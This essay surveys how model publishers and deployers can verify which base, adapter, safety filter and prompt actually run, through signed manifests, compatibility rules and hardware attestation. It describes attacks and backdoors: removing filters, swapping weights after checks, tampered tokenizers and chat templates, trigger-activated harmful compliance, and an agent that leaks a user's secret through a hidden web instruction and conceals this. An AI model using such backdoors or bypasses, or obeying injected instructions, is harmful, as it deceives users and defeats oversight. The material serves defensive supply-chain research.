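Of the 54 assemblies that separate signatures allow, 18 contain A2. Only three of those satisfy the rule: {B2, A2, F2} with P1, with P2, or with no system prompt. The other 36 assemblies don't contain A2, so the rule doesn't apply to them and the loader accepts them all. Further rules bring the total of 39 down:

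| Rules in force, each row adding to the one above | Accepted | Never released |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signatures only | 54 | 52 |
| A2 only on B2, and only with F2 or later | 39 | 37 |
| A1 only on B1, and only with F1 or later | 27 | 25 |
| All four components required | 6 | 4 |
| P1 only with A1, and P2 only with A2 | 3 | 1 |

The only remaining unreleased assembly is {B1, A1, F2, P1}, the old system with the new filter. Supporters of this approach could count that as a benefit, since customers who stay on R1 get the filter's fixes without waiting for a new release. But if F2 has a probe that reads the internals of B2, like the one in Anthropic's Fable, F2 may not work on B1. The maker of F2 should then add the rule *F2 only on B2*, which leaves only R1 and R2.

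Separate rules can therefore be as strict as an exact-set check if the makers of the adapters, prompts and filter all write their rules correctly. The deployer also has to require all four components. Otherwise an attacker can get around the makers' rules by deleting A2, F2 and P2 together, because B2 then runs alone and its maker did not require a filter.

An attacker who controls the download mirror might also withhold the rule if it travels as a separate attestation. If the loader treats a missing rule as no restriction, it will then run A2 on B1. A discussion on in-toto's issue tracker quotes the project's principle for avoiding this: a policy is monotonic if ignoring an attestation never turns a refusal into an acceptance. A deployer can follow the principle by refusing every combination that the maker's rule doesn't explicitly permit, so that withholding the rule only causes a refusal.

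This makes later warnings harder to deliver. GitHub's *Recent improvements to Artifact Attestations* (2025) explains that once an artifact passes verification in its tool, adding another attestation can't change the result. If the maker of A2 discovers a problem with F2, publishing a signed warning as another attestation won't make verification fail. The permission needs an expiry date, or the deployer needs a separate list of withdrawals.

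### Three approved pairs and an untested set

A rule about pairs can admit a set of three that nobody has examined, even when every pair has passed a real test. Leave the prompt aside and suppose a publisher has a customer who depends on the old adapter. It tests each upgrade for that customer separately, and it has already tested the new release:

| Tested set | What the test was for | Pair it seems to approve |
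|---|---|---|
| {B2, A2, F2} | The new release | B2 with F2 |
| {B2, A1, F1} | The new base for this customer | B2 with A1 |
| {B1, A1, F2} | The new filter for this customer | A1 with F2 |

All three sets pass, and the publisher signs the pairs in the right-hand column as compatible. The customer then installs both upgrades and runs {B2, A1, F2}. The loader accepts the set because every pair has approval, although nobody has run it before. The set could fail if, for example, F2 reads the base's internal activations and A1 shifts them differently on B2 than it did on B1. An attacker could also create the problem on purpose, with adapters that are harmful only in combination.

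Approving sets of three parts instead of pairs leaves the same problem for sets of four, because every three of the four parts can be approved together without anyone having approved all four.

### Names and version ranges

The rule for A2 identifies the base by digest but the filter by name and version. Digests have no order, so *F2 or later* depends on version numbers that the filter's maker assigns. When F3 comes out, the loader will accept it with A2, even though the adapter's maker wrote the rule before F3 existed.

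F3 might be designed for another base, or it might block less than F2, just as Fable 5.2 blocked less than Fable 5.1. A less strict filter may suit most users, but an adapter maker who relied on F2's strictness would want to test again.

Attackers can also exploit version numbers. In a dependency confusion attack, someone publishes a package with the same name as a company's private package but a higher version number, and the company's software installs it as the newest version. According to McCann, Alex Birsan demonstrated the attack in 2021 against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organisations. A rule containing *or later* should therefore specify who must sign the later version. A registry countersignature can help because it lets the deployer require that the filter come from one particular registry.

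In *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, independent researcher Brandes (2026) proposes a way to decide whether a name identifies an artifact firmly enough. Brandes scores the deployer's identification of the artifact from 0 to 3. A model repository with no fixed revision scores 1, a digest or fixed version scores 2, and a fixed version with supporting evidence, such as signatures or policy enforcement, scores 3. This score should be at least as high as the artifact's authority, meaning how much it can affect once it runs. The scores for control over how the artifact enters the organisation and for the ability to revoke it should also be at least that high. A filter in a production system would probably have an authority of 3, so a bare *F2 or later* would fall short, though it might be acceptable in a sandbox.

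### Requiring a test of the exact set

Supporters of separate signing can reply to both problems that the policy can require a signed test result for the exact set, from a tester the deployer trusts. The set {B2, A1, F2} then fails because it has no such result, and F3 can't be deployed until someone tests it with the other components. These results can use in-toto's existing test-result predicate, which has fields for the outcome, the configuration and the tests passed.

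Testing complete sets rather than pairs may add less work than it seems. Suppose a company has one base, fifty adapters and three system prompts. When it gets a new filter, it has 54 new pairs to test (one with the base, fifty with the adapters and three with the prompts), or 150 complete sets. But the company needs results only for the sets it runs. If each adapter goes with just one of the prompts, it needs fifty complete tests, slightly fewer than the number of pairs. Testing a filter with an adapter requires a base anyway.

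Recording the result so that it applies only to the whole set is harder. A tester could sign one statement with B2, A2, F2 and P2 as its subjects. However, in-toto defines each subject as a single artifact, and a user on its issue tracker couldn't tell from the specification whether all the subjects must match or only one. The user warned that checking only one would let an attacker drop artifacts from the set. A loader that looked up A2 alone would find its digest in the statement and accept it, even if A2 was about to run on B1.

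Sigstore's *Cosign Attestation Specifications*, written for container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run), also allows several subjects. A verifier must relate the subject field to the one image it is checking, but the specification includes no way to require that the other subjects be present.

The in-toto statement has no standard field for "valid only together with", and neither do the release claims that Tan and colleagues put into CycloneDX. This doesn't settle whether the full CycloneDX and SPDX standards can express such a restriction. SLSA's *Verification summary*, a signed record that someone applied a policy to an artifact, has fields for the policy, the evidence and the result. It can also count the security levels of dependencies, but this doesn't restrict which dependencies may be combined. SLSA's *Dependency provenance* covers admitting outside components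 one at a time.

A maker could put the rule in the free-form annotations field that in-toto provides for information useful to a policy, but only a verifier written to look for it there would enforce it. The in-toto project also invites people to raise use cases that its predicate types don't cover, which could lead to a common format for compatibility rules. Deployers would still have to write policies that use the format, and Melara and Kuppusamy (2025) acknowledge in *Harnessing in-toto Attestations for Security and Compliance with Next-Gen Policies* that consumers and auditors find it difficult to define intuitive policies for the attestations they have.

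A tester can avoid the problem with subjects by writing the four digests, their roles and the settings into one small file and making that file the only subject of the test result. The loader checks the tester's signature on the result, then compares the running set with the file. This is an exact-set check on a release manifest, with the tester's signature in place of the publisher's. The hospital's own staff could do the testing.

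## The case for proving what was actually loaded

In both approaches so far, the final check is made by the loader, which usually runs on somebody else's machine. A customer who sends a question to a company's chatbot can't see the loader or the files. The company could publish a valid release manifest for R2 and still run {B2, A2, P2}, with no filter. Supporters of the third view want evidence about the running system, signed with a key that the operator doesn't control.

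A valid signature on stored files proves little about what runs. The operator may have switched off the check, or may send users' requests to the model without passing them through the filter. Even a loader that checks every file may read different bytes when it loads them a moment later.

The information operators give customers doesn't prove what was loaded. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, examined the most detailed kind they could find, a field in which OpenAI returned an identifier for the configuration that served each request. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 of these identifiers for six model names, using the same account, prompt and settings throughout. They received between 37 and 223 different identifiers for each name, and the most common one never accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's answers.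 Four of the six names were dated versions, which researchers and auditors tend to treat as fixed.

OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the identifier depends on. A new value may reflect only a different server, so the study doesn't show that OpenAI changed any weights or filters. But a customer can't use the identifier to check whether today's system is the one tested last month.

### How remote attestation works

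A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the cloud company's own software. One form, the confidential virtual machine, holds a complete operating system and its applications. Intel's version is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what started inside such an environment. It has four steps:

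1. **Measuring.** As the environment starts, the hardware and its firmware compute digests of the code and data they load. They often combine these in a chain, m_new = H(m_old, h), where h is the digest of the next component and H is the hash function. The final value, called the measurement, depends on every component and on their order.
2. **Signing.** The hardware signs the measurement with a key that the operator can't read and that the manufacturer has certified.
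3. **Comparing.** The verifier, who may be a customer or an auditor, checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. The verifier then compares the measurement with a published reference value for the approved software.
4. **Binding.** The signed report includes a random number that the verifier has just chosen, which stops the operator from replaying an old report. It also includes something that ties it to the current exchange, such as the public key of the connection or a digest of the answer.

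If the hardware measures all four components of the running example, each of the 54 assemblies gives a different measurement, and the verifier accepts only the two that match R1 and R2. Leaving out the filter changes the measurement, just as swapping it does.

Without the binding step, a company could produce its reports on a machine running the signed configuration and answer its customers from another machine. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype that prevents this for a chat between a laptop and a cloud server. The laptop generates a new key pair for each session and agrees on a shared secret directly with the protected environment, so a second machine can't read or answer the messages.

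### The gap between checking and loading

Attestation can show which loader started, but the loader still has to open the model's files. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) describes a service built to handle both steps. A cloud operator owns the machine, a company owns a private adapter, and a client has confidential text. The base model is Qwen3-0.6B, which is small and public, and the adapter adapts it to extract hotel and restaurant requirements from conversations.

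The adapter's owner verifies the service before sending it the key that decrypts the adapter, and the client verifies it before sending the text. The hardware's signed report contains a digest that covers the verifier's random number, the session, the verifier's role and the public key of the actual connection. If the operator forwards a genuine report from another machine, the public keys don't match and the verifier stops.

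The team started the approved system three times, and both parties' checks accepted it each time. They then changed the program but kept its self-reported name, and in another test changed the start-up parameters. The checks rejected both versions, and neither the adapter's key nor the client's text left its owner.

Inside the environment, the loader handles the model's files as follows:

1. It compares the set of file names with the manifest and stops if they differ.
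2. It reads each file into memory and checks the digest.
3. It builds the model from those same bytes in memory, without opening the files again.

The loader uses the names and digests to check that the set of files matches exactly. The third step closes a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, in which a file can change after it is checked but before it is used. To test how much this mattered, the team compared the loader with one that makes the same digest checks but then passes the file's path to the inference software, which opens the file a second time. They used a changeable directory and replaced the base weights at different moments.

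| Condition | Loader that uses the checked bytes | Loader that reopens the path |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement | Same outputs as the other loader in all 180 pairs | Same outputs as the other loader in all 180 pairs |
| Base replaced before the check | Rejected | Rejected |
| Base replaced after the check | All 180 outputs unchanged | All 180 outputs changed |

In the bottom right cell, the digest check had passed, but the system ran weights other than the approved ones. If B2 were the approved base and B1 the replacement, every signature and manifest would be valid while the system ran A2 on B1. The team deliberately made the replacement at the worst moment, so the result shows that the gap exists, not how often anyone exploits it.

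A read-only disk image also closes the gap. When Li and colleagues put the files in one, both loaders gave identical outputs in all 144 comparisons, and the system blocked all 24 attempts to write to the files. A publisher can therefore make the files read-only or pass the checked bytes directly to the model, but only the second method works if the directory has to stay writable.

The safer loader wasn't much slower. Its median time to load the model was 6.17 seconds, against 5.62 seconds for the loader that reopened the path. The ratio in paired tests was 1.08, with a 95% interval from 0.90 to 1.30, so the difference could be due to chance. But the base model's files came to only 393 MB. A base of more than a hundred gigabytes would be a harder test, because the loader has to keep the checked bytes in memory until it has built the model.

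The service also fixes the adapter's scale, since a scale of zero would cancel the adapter. In a separate test, turning the adapter off changed the output in all 144 comparisons, and setting its scale to zero gave exactly the same outputs as turning it off. The final service has no command for either, and the measurement covers the program that sets the scale.

Requests through the service took 0.94% longer than running the same model directly. Both versions ran inside a TDX environment, so this figure doesn't include any slowdown from TDX. The set-up also had weaknesses that a strict customer might not accept. The cloud platform's security status was out of date, and the verifiers' policy made an explicit exception for it. Secure Boot, which restricts the software that a machine may start, was off. The service had one base and one adapter but no safety filter, so this set-up doesn't test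 whether attestation would reveal a missing filter.

### Proof that a filter ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the missing filter directly. In its scenario, a developer offers an AI agent, a system that can use tools as well as answer questions, and claims to run a particular safety filter (a "guardrail") on it. Users can't see whether the filter is there, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent because its prompts are a trade secret.

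The proposed solution is a public wrapper program that contains the filter's code and handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The protected environment measures the wrapper at start-up. The developer then loads the private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover. For each answer, the hardware signs a document containing the measurement and a digest of the question and answer.

A user can check the document offline by verifying the cloud provider's signature, computing the expected measurement from the wrapper's public source code, and recomputing the digest of the question and answer. If all three checks pass, the approved wrapper produced this answer to this question.

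The team tested the system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They changed a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100, and the answer in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. These trials show that the implementation does what the design requires, but the team didn't test attacks that get around the filter while leaving its code intact.

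| Task | Protected | Ordinary | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter (Llama Guard 3) | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 29.7% |
| Answer, in the safety test | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38.0% |
| Fact-checking filter (Loki) | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 27.8% |
| Answer, in the fact-checking test | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 24.8% |

Times varied widely between requests. Producing the signed document added about 0.1 seconds, and verifying it took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary machine that could run the agent, mainly because the whole filter environment has to fit in protected memory. That price may be acceptable for a financial adviser whose customers want proof, but less so for a free chatbot.

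Jin and colleagues warn against presenting the proof as evidence of safety. In their test, Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. A malicious developer can also study the public filter and write an agent whose harmful answers get past it. An agent that can run commands inside the environment might also bypass the filter through a flaw in the wrapper. To reduce this last risk, Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer supply only prompts, not executable code.

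The measurement also doesn't cover models that run on outside services, as the agent's base model and Llama Guard both did in the experiments. The wrapper's code fixes which service it calls and how, and the wrapper can check that it has reached the right server, but it can't measure the weights there. If the service replaced one version of the filter with another, the proof would still verify.

Even with the filter's weights inside the wrapper, the proof would verify only the filter, which is one of the four components. In the running example, a wrapper containing F2 would rule out any system with F1 or no filter. The developer could still choose either base, either adapter or none, and either prompt or none, which leaves 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 assemblies. A user could therefore confirm that the filter ran, but not that the system is R2.

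### One measurement for the whole configuration

The measurement has to cover the whole configuration to identify R2. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes such a design for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. If applicants could see the scoring rubric, they might write for the model instead of proposing good research. But an applicant who appeals needs some assurance that the agency used the rubric it had approved.

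The protected environment measures the weights, the rubric, the prompt template, the security settings and the program that runs the model, and combines the measurements into one value. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a reference manifest listing the digests of the approved program, weights, rubric and template, and puts it in a public log. An outside verifier compares the measurement with this manifest. If an operator swaps the rubric but keeps the model, the measurement changes and the comparison fails.

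The design also ties the measurement to each evaluation. Inside the environment, the program combines the system prompt, rubric and proposal into the model's input and computes a digest of it. After the model answers, the program computes a digest of the output. It signs both digests together with the measurement, a timestamp and the digests of the submitted proposal. An appeal board can use this record to check that the approved configuration scored the file the applicant submitted, and that nobody altered the score afterwards.

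This is an exact-set check that someone outside the machine can verify. A publisher of R2 could do the same by including A2, with its scale, and F2 in the measurement. Unlike Jin and colleagues' system, the design is only a proposal, and Bicakci reports no timings or attacks.

The design allows the hardware to measure a pointer to encrypted weights instead of the weights, which would avoid measuring a very large file at start-up but could reopen the gap between checking and loading. The program then has to check the weights when they arrive and use the same bytes it checked, as Li and colleagues' loader does.

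The design also depends on who keeps the reference manifest. If the agency alone controls it, the agency can approve a new rubric whenever it likes and every evaluation will still match, although the public log will show the change. Bicakci recommends giving the manifest to an independent body. A match also does not show that the rubric is fair or that the model applied it well. The agency has to establish both through separate audits and human review.

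### Who controls the machine

A company that hosts a model can use attestation to prove its configuration to customers. The LessWrong essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* says that Apple, Google and Meta already run AI services in protected environments, mainly to keep users' data private. In the OpenAI talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali proposes using the same techniques to support safety guardrails.

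The proof is useful only if outsiders know what the measured software does. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system for this purpose, describes the assurances of Google's service as difficult to verify. The operator also has to cooperate because, as Ristea and Mavroudis point out, customers can't obtain attestation from a provider that doesn't offer it. A missing report therefore doesn't prove that the filter is missing, although a large customer could refuse to buy without a report.

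Attestation gives the publisher more control when a customer runs the publisher's closed model on the customer's own machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a model's owner could allow this without revealing the weights, which the customer receives in encrypted form. In Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025), the decryption key enters the protected environment only after attestation succeeds, and the weights are readable only in that environment's memory.

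The publisher can then make the filter a condition of running the model. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*, the model provider controls the image of the confidential virtual machine, so the provider can include F2 in it. If a customer deletes F2, the measurement changes and the publisher withholds the key, leaving the customer with only an encrypted file.

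A publisher of open weights has no key to withhold. Suppose it releases all four components of R2 for anyone to download, with a perfect release manifest. Someone can delete F2 and run the other three in ordinary software. The signatures on B2, A2 and P2 are still valid, and the release manifest would show that F2 is missing, but nobody makes this person check it. If the publisher supplies a loader that requires the full set, the person can edit the loader or use a different one.

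A publisher's signature can't stop someone from removing the filter from downloaded weights on their own machine. Attestation doesn't help either, because the only people who could demand a report are the operator and whoever the operator chooses to serve. Publishing an exact-set manifest for an open model still protects people who want the approved system.

Customers of a company that hosts open weights are in a better position. Ristea and Mavroudis list removing guardrails among the changes such a host could make without its users' knowledge. The host can use attestation to show customers that it runs B2 with F2 for them, even though it could legally and technically run B2 without F2 for somebody else.

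Li and colleagues' arrangement combines a public base with an encrypted adapter, which puts it between open and closed weights. The owner of A2 can withhold its key unless the environment also contains the filter F2. An operator can then run the base B2 alone but can't run A2 without the filter. How much protection this gives depends on what the adapter does. If A2 adds a dangerous skill, such as finding software flaws, the operator can't use that skill without the filter. If A2 contains the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, the operator can avoid both the refusals and the filter by leaving A2 out.

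### Trust in the hardware

Attestation replaces trust in the operator with trust in the company that made the hardware and the company that runs the key system. An attacker who obtains the signing key can produce a valid report for R2 from any machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore say the service provider must guarantee that this key is safe and that the measuring is correct.

Outsiders can inspect only part of what they have to trust. *Security Model*, from Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, acknowledges that some low-level firmware is closed source. Attestation can show that the firmware is genuine and which version it is, but customers can't audit it as they can audit open code. For the graphics processor, Cohere relies on the chip's maker, NVIDIA, both to sign the reference values and to provide the service that compares the chip's measurements with them.

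According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the company's platform does not protect against physical attacks, side channels (in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing), flawed inference code, or a compromised administrator of the keys. Physical attacks matter most for closed models on customers' premises, where the person with a motive to remove the filter also has physical access to the machine.

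A zero-knowledge proof is mathematical, so it would avoid much of this reliance on hardware. It lets an operator show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the weights. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, this slows the model by several orders of magnitude. For large language models, hardware attestation is more practical for now.

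The verifier also needs to know which measurements to accept. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that users review the code themselves or rely on a trusted auditor. Most users will do neither unless someone publishes a list of accepted measurements for them. The list also has to change, because a machine rolled back to R1 produces a genuine report with R1's measurement, and a verifier whose list still includes that value will accept the rollback.

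### Changes after start-up

A start-up measurement covers only what the environment contained at start-up. In Red Hat's design, the environment fetches the encrypted model package after attestation, and Jin and colleagues' wrapper receives the private agent after the hardware has measured the wrapper. For the measurement to cover a component that arrives later, the measured program has to contain a rule for accepting that component, ideally its exact digest.

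If the loader's rule for accepting components is loose, attestation proves only that the loader applied that loose rule. Suppose the measured loader accepts any adapter, filter or prompt with a valid signature, as in the original example, and fetches these components after it has been measured. Its measurement is then the same for all 54 assemblies. The customer receives a valid report, signed by genuine hardware, that doesn't distinguish R2 from the 52 systems nobody released. To let the customer rule out those 52 systems, the loader would have to enforce the release manifest or add each late component to a new signed report.

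Remote services are harder to include. Shiina and colleagues point out that a confidential virtual machine doesn't by itself restrict what its software sends over the network. If F2 runs on another company's server, that server needs its own attestation, and so does a search engine or any other tool whose behaviour matters to the release. Most such tools don't provide attestation.

Text that arrives during a session can change what a system does even when its components stay the same. In a demonstration with invented data, a user told Shiina and colleagues' agent a secret, asked the agent not to share it, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to an outside address. The agent did so and told the user only the opening hours. The approved software was running throughout, so a check of its start-up measurement would have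 found nothing wrong.

The CORDE system logs the content, recipient and purpose of every outgoing message before sending it, and the user can inspect the log. In 723 test tasks that called outside services, logging added 0.44% to the average time. The log lets the user discover a leak afterwards, but it doesn't prevent the leak or show what software the recipient runs.

In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) try to prevent such actions. For each user request, their system produces a signed policy listing the expected tool calls, the permitted system calls and the regulations that apply. A monitor inside the protected environment blocks any action that the policy doesn't allow and records its decision. Under a policy that allowed only a page lookup, the monitor would block the message containing the secret. They report that the attestations add less than 1% overhead.

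An operator might also change the system prompt partway through a session. A new report with every answer would expose the change only if the report covers the system prompt. Jin and colleagues' system signs a digest of the user's question and the answer, but it treats the developer's system prompt as part of the private agent, so the proof stays valid if the prompt changes. Bicakci's design computes its digest over the full text the model reads, including the system prompt. To detect a swap from P2 to P1 mid-conversation, a verifier would need that fuller digest with each answer and a way to check that the text included P2, without necessarily seeing it.

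## Whether leaving some files outside the signature matters

A manifest, compatibility rule or hardware measurement protects only the files someone chose to include. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes a common practice in which teams sign the weights, container images or software packages but treat templates and configuration files as interface code that anyone may edit.

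One reason to leave prompts and configuration files outside the signature is that people can read them for signs of tampering, which they can't do with weights. Another is that operators edit these files often, so a signature that covered them would need frequent renewal.

The opposing view is that the signature should cover every file that affects behaviour. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists compromised adapters, tokenizer manipulation and hidden prompt templates among the supply-chain risks, and recommends signatures and hashes against them. Suppose the publisher of R2 signs only B2. An attacker can then write a new adapter, filter or prompt, and the check on B2 will still pass. This makes far more assemblies possible than the earlier 54, which used only authentic components.

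### Altered tokenizers

A tokenizer is usually a plain text file, and hundreds of models derived from the same base may use the same one. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* describes how an edit to this file can reverse an instruction. In its example, the edited file gives the word "deny" the number for "allow", so a request to deny all unauthorised users becomes a request to allow them. An edit can also corrupt a correct answer when the tokenizer converts the model's output back into text.

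The attacker needs write access to the repository or to the copy in the user's cache. NVIDIA therefore recommends checking the tokenizer at runtime as well as in storage. Investigators may also miss the cause if their logs contain only text and not the token IDs the model received.

*Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026) shows that editing a model's tokenizer can change an agent's actions. Divyanshu, who works at the AI security company HiddenLayer, changed a single string in the tokenizer of Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft. In one demonstration, a user asked for a list of files and the agent ran a command that deleted one. In another, web requests went through a server that the attacker controlled. In a third, every tool call carried an extra call that the user hadn't requested. The weights were unchanged in all three, so a check on them would have passed.

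These demonstrations don't include success rates, but the mechanism doesn't depend much on chance, because the tokenizer produces the attacker's text whenever the model outputs the affected number. Divyanshu reports that the attack works in three common file formats and survives fine-tuning, which normally keeps the existing vocabulary, and recommends signing the entire model package. Holmes (2026), in *Tampered Tokenizers*, argues for the same remedy on behalf of ControlPlane, a consultancy that sells supply-chain security services.

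Tokenizer files can also change by accident. Trend Micro's *When Tokenizers Drift* warns that a bug or an unchecked edit can make the same text use two or three times as many tokens, which raises costs and leaves less room for the conversation. A digest check on the tokenizer would catch these mistakes too.

### Altered prompt templates

The argument that people can read text files is weaker for prompt templates, because many of them are small programs. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered only the template in eighteen models from seven families. When a particular phrase appeared in the user's message, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. The team measured no loss when the phrase was absent.

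The change took fewer than ten lines, in templates that can run to hundreds. Hugging Face's automatic scans flagged none of the altered files. A careful human reader might have caught the change, but as Fogel and colleagues point out, a developer who trusts the source has little reason to inspect the template.

A genuine safety filter doesn't make up for an altered template. The template adds its text after the user has written the message, so a filter that screens only what the user wrote never receives the addition. A filter on the model's output would have a better chance of catching the harm, provided it was visible there. In tests of agents over 3,868 episodes from two benchmarks, the altered templates also got past every defence against injected instructions that the benchmarks offered.

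The altered files were in GGUF, a format that stores weights, tokenizer and template together. A digest therefore covers the template only if it is computed over the whole file, not just the weights. But model makers usually publish weights at full precision, and volunteers convert them into the quantized GGUF files that most people download. Conversion changes the bytes, so the maker's signature no longer verifies. At best, the user can check the volunteer's signature, which shows who converted the model but not whether the template is original.

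A template can do harm without any malicious edit. *ChatBug*, an earlier study cited by Fogel and colleagues, found that a model may comply with requests it would normally refuse if the template's format differs from the one used in training. In that case, the model and the template can both be genuine, and a signature on each would verify.

### Two files that act only together

Arif and colleagues built an attack that is hard to find by inspecting one file at a time. Their systems used a wrapper script, which builds the prompt and formats the model's answer, and a metadata file, which holds settings that the wrapper reads. The wrapper contained a hidden condition and added text to the answer only if values in the metadata file met it. Someone who read the metadata file would see only digests, and the wrapper did nothing unusual without those values.

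The team tested fifteen deployments without changing any weights. Some ran open models locally, and others used closed models through their providers' interfaces. The hidden condition worked as designed every time. For ethical reasons, the added text was a harmless banner, and the team counted the attack as successful if the banner remained in the final output.

These are the success rates in the five main deployments. Under partial signing, the signature covered the weights or software packages but not the two altered files.

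| Model | No defence | Inspection of the metadata file | Partial signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

An operator who monitored only answer quality would probably have noticed nothing. On six of the seven benchmarks, the score changed by less than two percentage points. The exception was image captioning, where the banner counted as part of the caption. That score recovered once the team removed the banner.

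The attack is less practical than the table suggests because the hidden condition also needs a secret key, which somebody has to supply when the system runs. Downloading the two files isn't enough to trigger it, so an outside attacker would also need a way to get the key into the victim's settings.

### Why success fell under partial signing

A signature that doesn't cover the altered files shouldn't affect them. But average success in the five main deployments fell from 0.95 to 0.78, which might suggest that signing the weights gives some protection.

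The published figures don't support Arif and colleagues' explanation for the lower success rates under partial signing. They report that the hidden condition still held every time, and they classify partial signing as a defence that doesn't block it. They attribute the lower rates to how systems displayed or parsed the output, and to filtering by the defences. Filtering could explain the results for PromptShield, which can flag or suppress suspicious text and reduced success to between 0.68 and 0.76. But a signature check doesn't filter text, and the systems also had to display and parse the output when there was no defence.

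In 14 of the 15 deployments, success under partial signing was exactly 0.02 higher than under inspection of the metadata file, and in the other it was 0.03 higher. Independent measurements would normally vary more than this, because the two defences examine different things and the models differ in size, maker and purpose. Some step common to the tests with defences, perhaps in the scoring, may have lowered both sets of results.

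The fall is therefore poor evidence that partial signing helps. The experiment does show that the banner still appeared in 73% to 82% of outputs, across all fifteen deployments, while the signed files were intact.

### Whether signing the whole bundle stops the attack

Arif and colleagues write that if the publisher signs the weights, wrapper and metadata together, and the system verifies them when it runs, the attack is "blocked by construction". This claim comes from the security argument for exact sets, not from a measurement, and the argument assumes that the attacker can't sign with the publisher's key.

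But the attacker in the study is a malicious developer, who might have a signing key. Suppose this developer takes somebody else's model, adds the altered wrapper and metadata, and uploads the bundle under a new name. The original signature no longer verifies, but the developer can sign the new bundle, and the check will pass unless the user requires the original publisher's signature. Even that requirement doesn't help if the malicious developer is the original publisher.

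Signing the whole bundle blocks the attack only if the signer is honest and the user knows whose signature to expect. It still protects against a common danger, an attacker who controls a mirror or cache but has no accepted key.

The team's own defence, TIF-BAH, also depends on an honest source. It compares the wrapper with a trusted digest before the model runs, and logs which wrapper produced each answer. In the team's deployment, it blocked the altered wrapper, reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point and increased response times by less than 0.5%. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the defence can't detect a malicious wrapper if the trusted digest was made from that wrapper.

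TIF-BAH is more lenient than an ordinary digest check because it ignores comments and some differences in spacing. This avoids false alarms when somebody tidies the file, but in a language such as Python, where indentation determines which lines belong together, ignoring spacing could hide a real change. The digest covers the wrapper but not the metadata file, so a publisher would still need a signed manifest to protect the settings.

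### Signing only part of the weights

A publisher who signs a model's weights can still leave some of them out of the signature. Some recent models store part of what they have learned in a large lookup table. As they process text, they retrieve a few entries from the table, and a small group of other weights controls how strongly those entries affect the result.

*BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open 176-billion-weight model released in August 2026. The attack changed only six tensors (arrays of weights), which make up 0.019% of the total, and left the rest of the model, including the lookup table, identical to the original. The altered model often complied with harmful requests if they contained a trigger phrase.

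The team trained a separate copy of the model for each of two standard sets of harmful requests. All the requests used wording intended to get past the model's refusals. The table gives the share that drew a harmful answer:

| Model and input | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no phrase | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original, with phrase | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered, no phrase | 0.9% | 0.0% |
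| Altered, with phrase | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The samples are small, with standard errors of 4.7 and 6.8 percentage points in the bottom row, but the effect is much larger than either. Someone testing the altered model without the phrase would find it about as safe as the original. It also answered ordinary factual questions nearly as well, getting 84% correct against the original's 87%.

Checking the lookup table would have missed the attack. The team left the table unchanged in a much smaller model built for the study and still got the attacker's chosen answer on 90.3% of inputs containing the trigger. Changing some table entries as well raised the rate only to 96.6%.

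BadEngram changed only weights, so it isn't evidence that a publisher must sign the tokenizer or the prompt. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the six tensors are in the same files as other weights, so a signature on all the weight files would expose the change. The danger is greater if a publisher distributes the lookup table separately, as some designs allow, and signs only one of the two parts.

Fogel and colleagues also wrote a program that verifies the model before loading it. The publisher signs a manifest that contains the digest of every weight file and of any separate memory file, and that ties the memory file to its intended base. The program should reject missing, added or modified files. In a test on the full Qwen model, it accepted the original and rejected the altered version, identifying the six tensors that had changed.

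This is the kind of measurement missing from Arif and colleagues' argument, but it covers a different attack. The test included only modified tensors, not missing or added files. The program also can't detect an attack that the publisher signed or a change made after verification, which are the usual limits.

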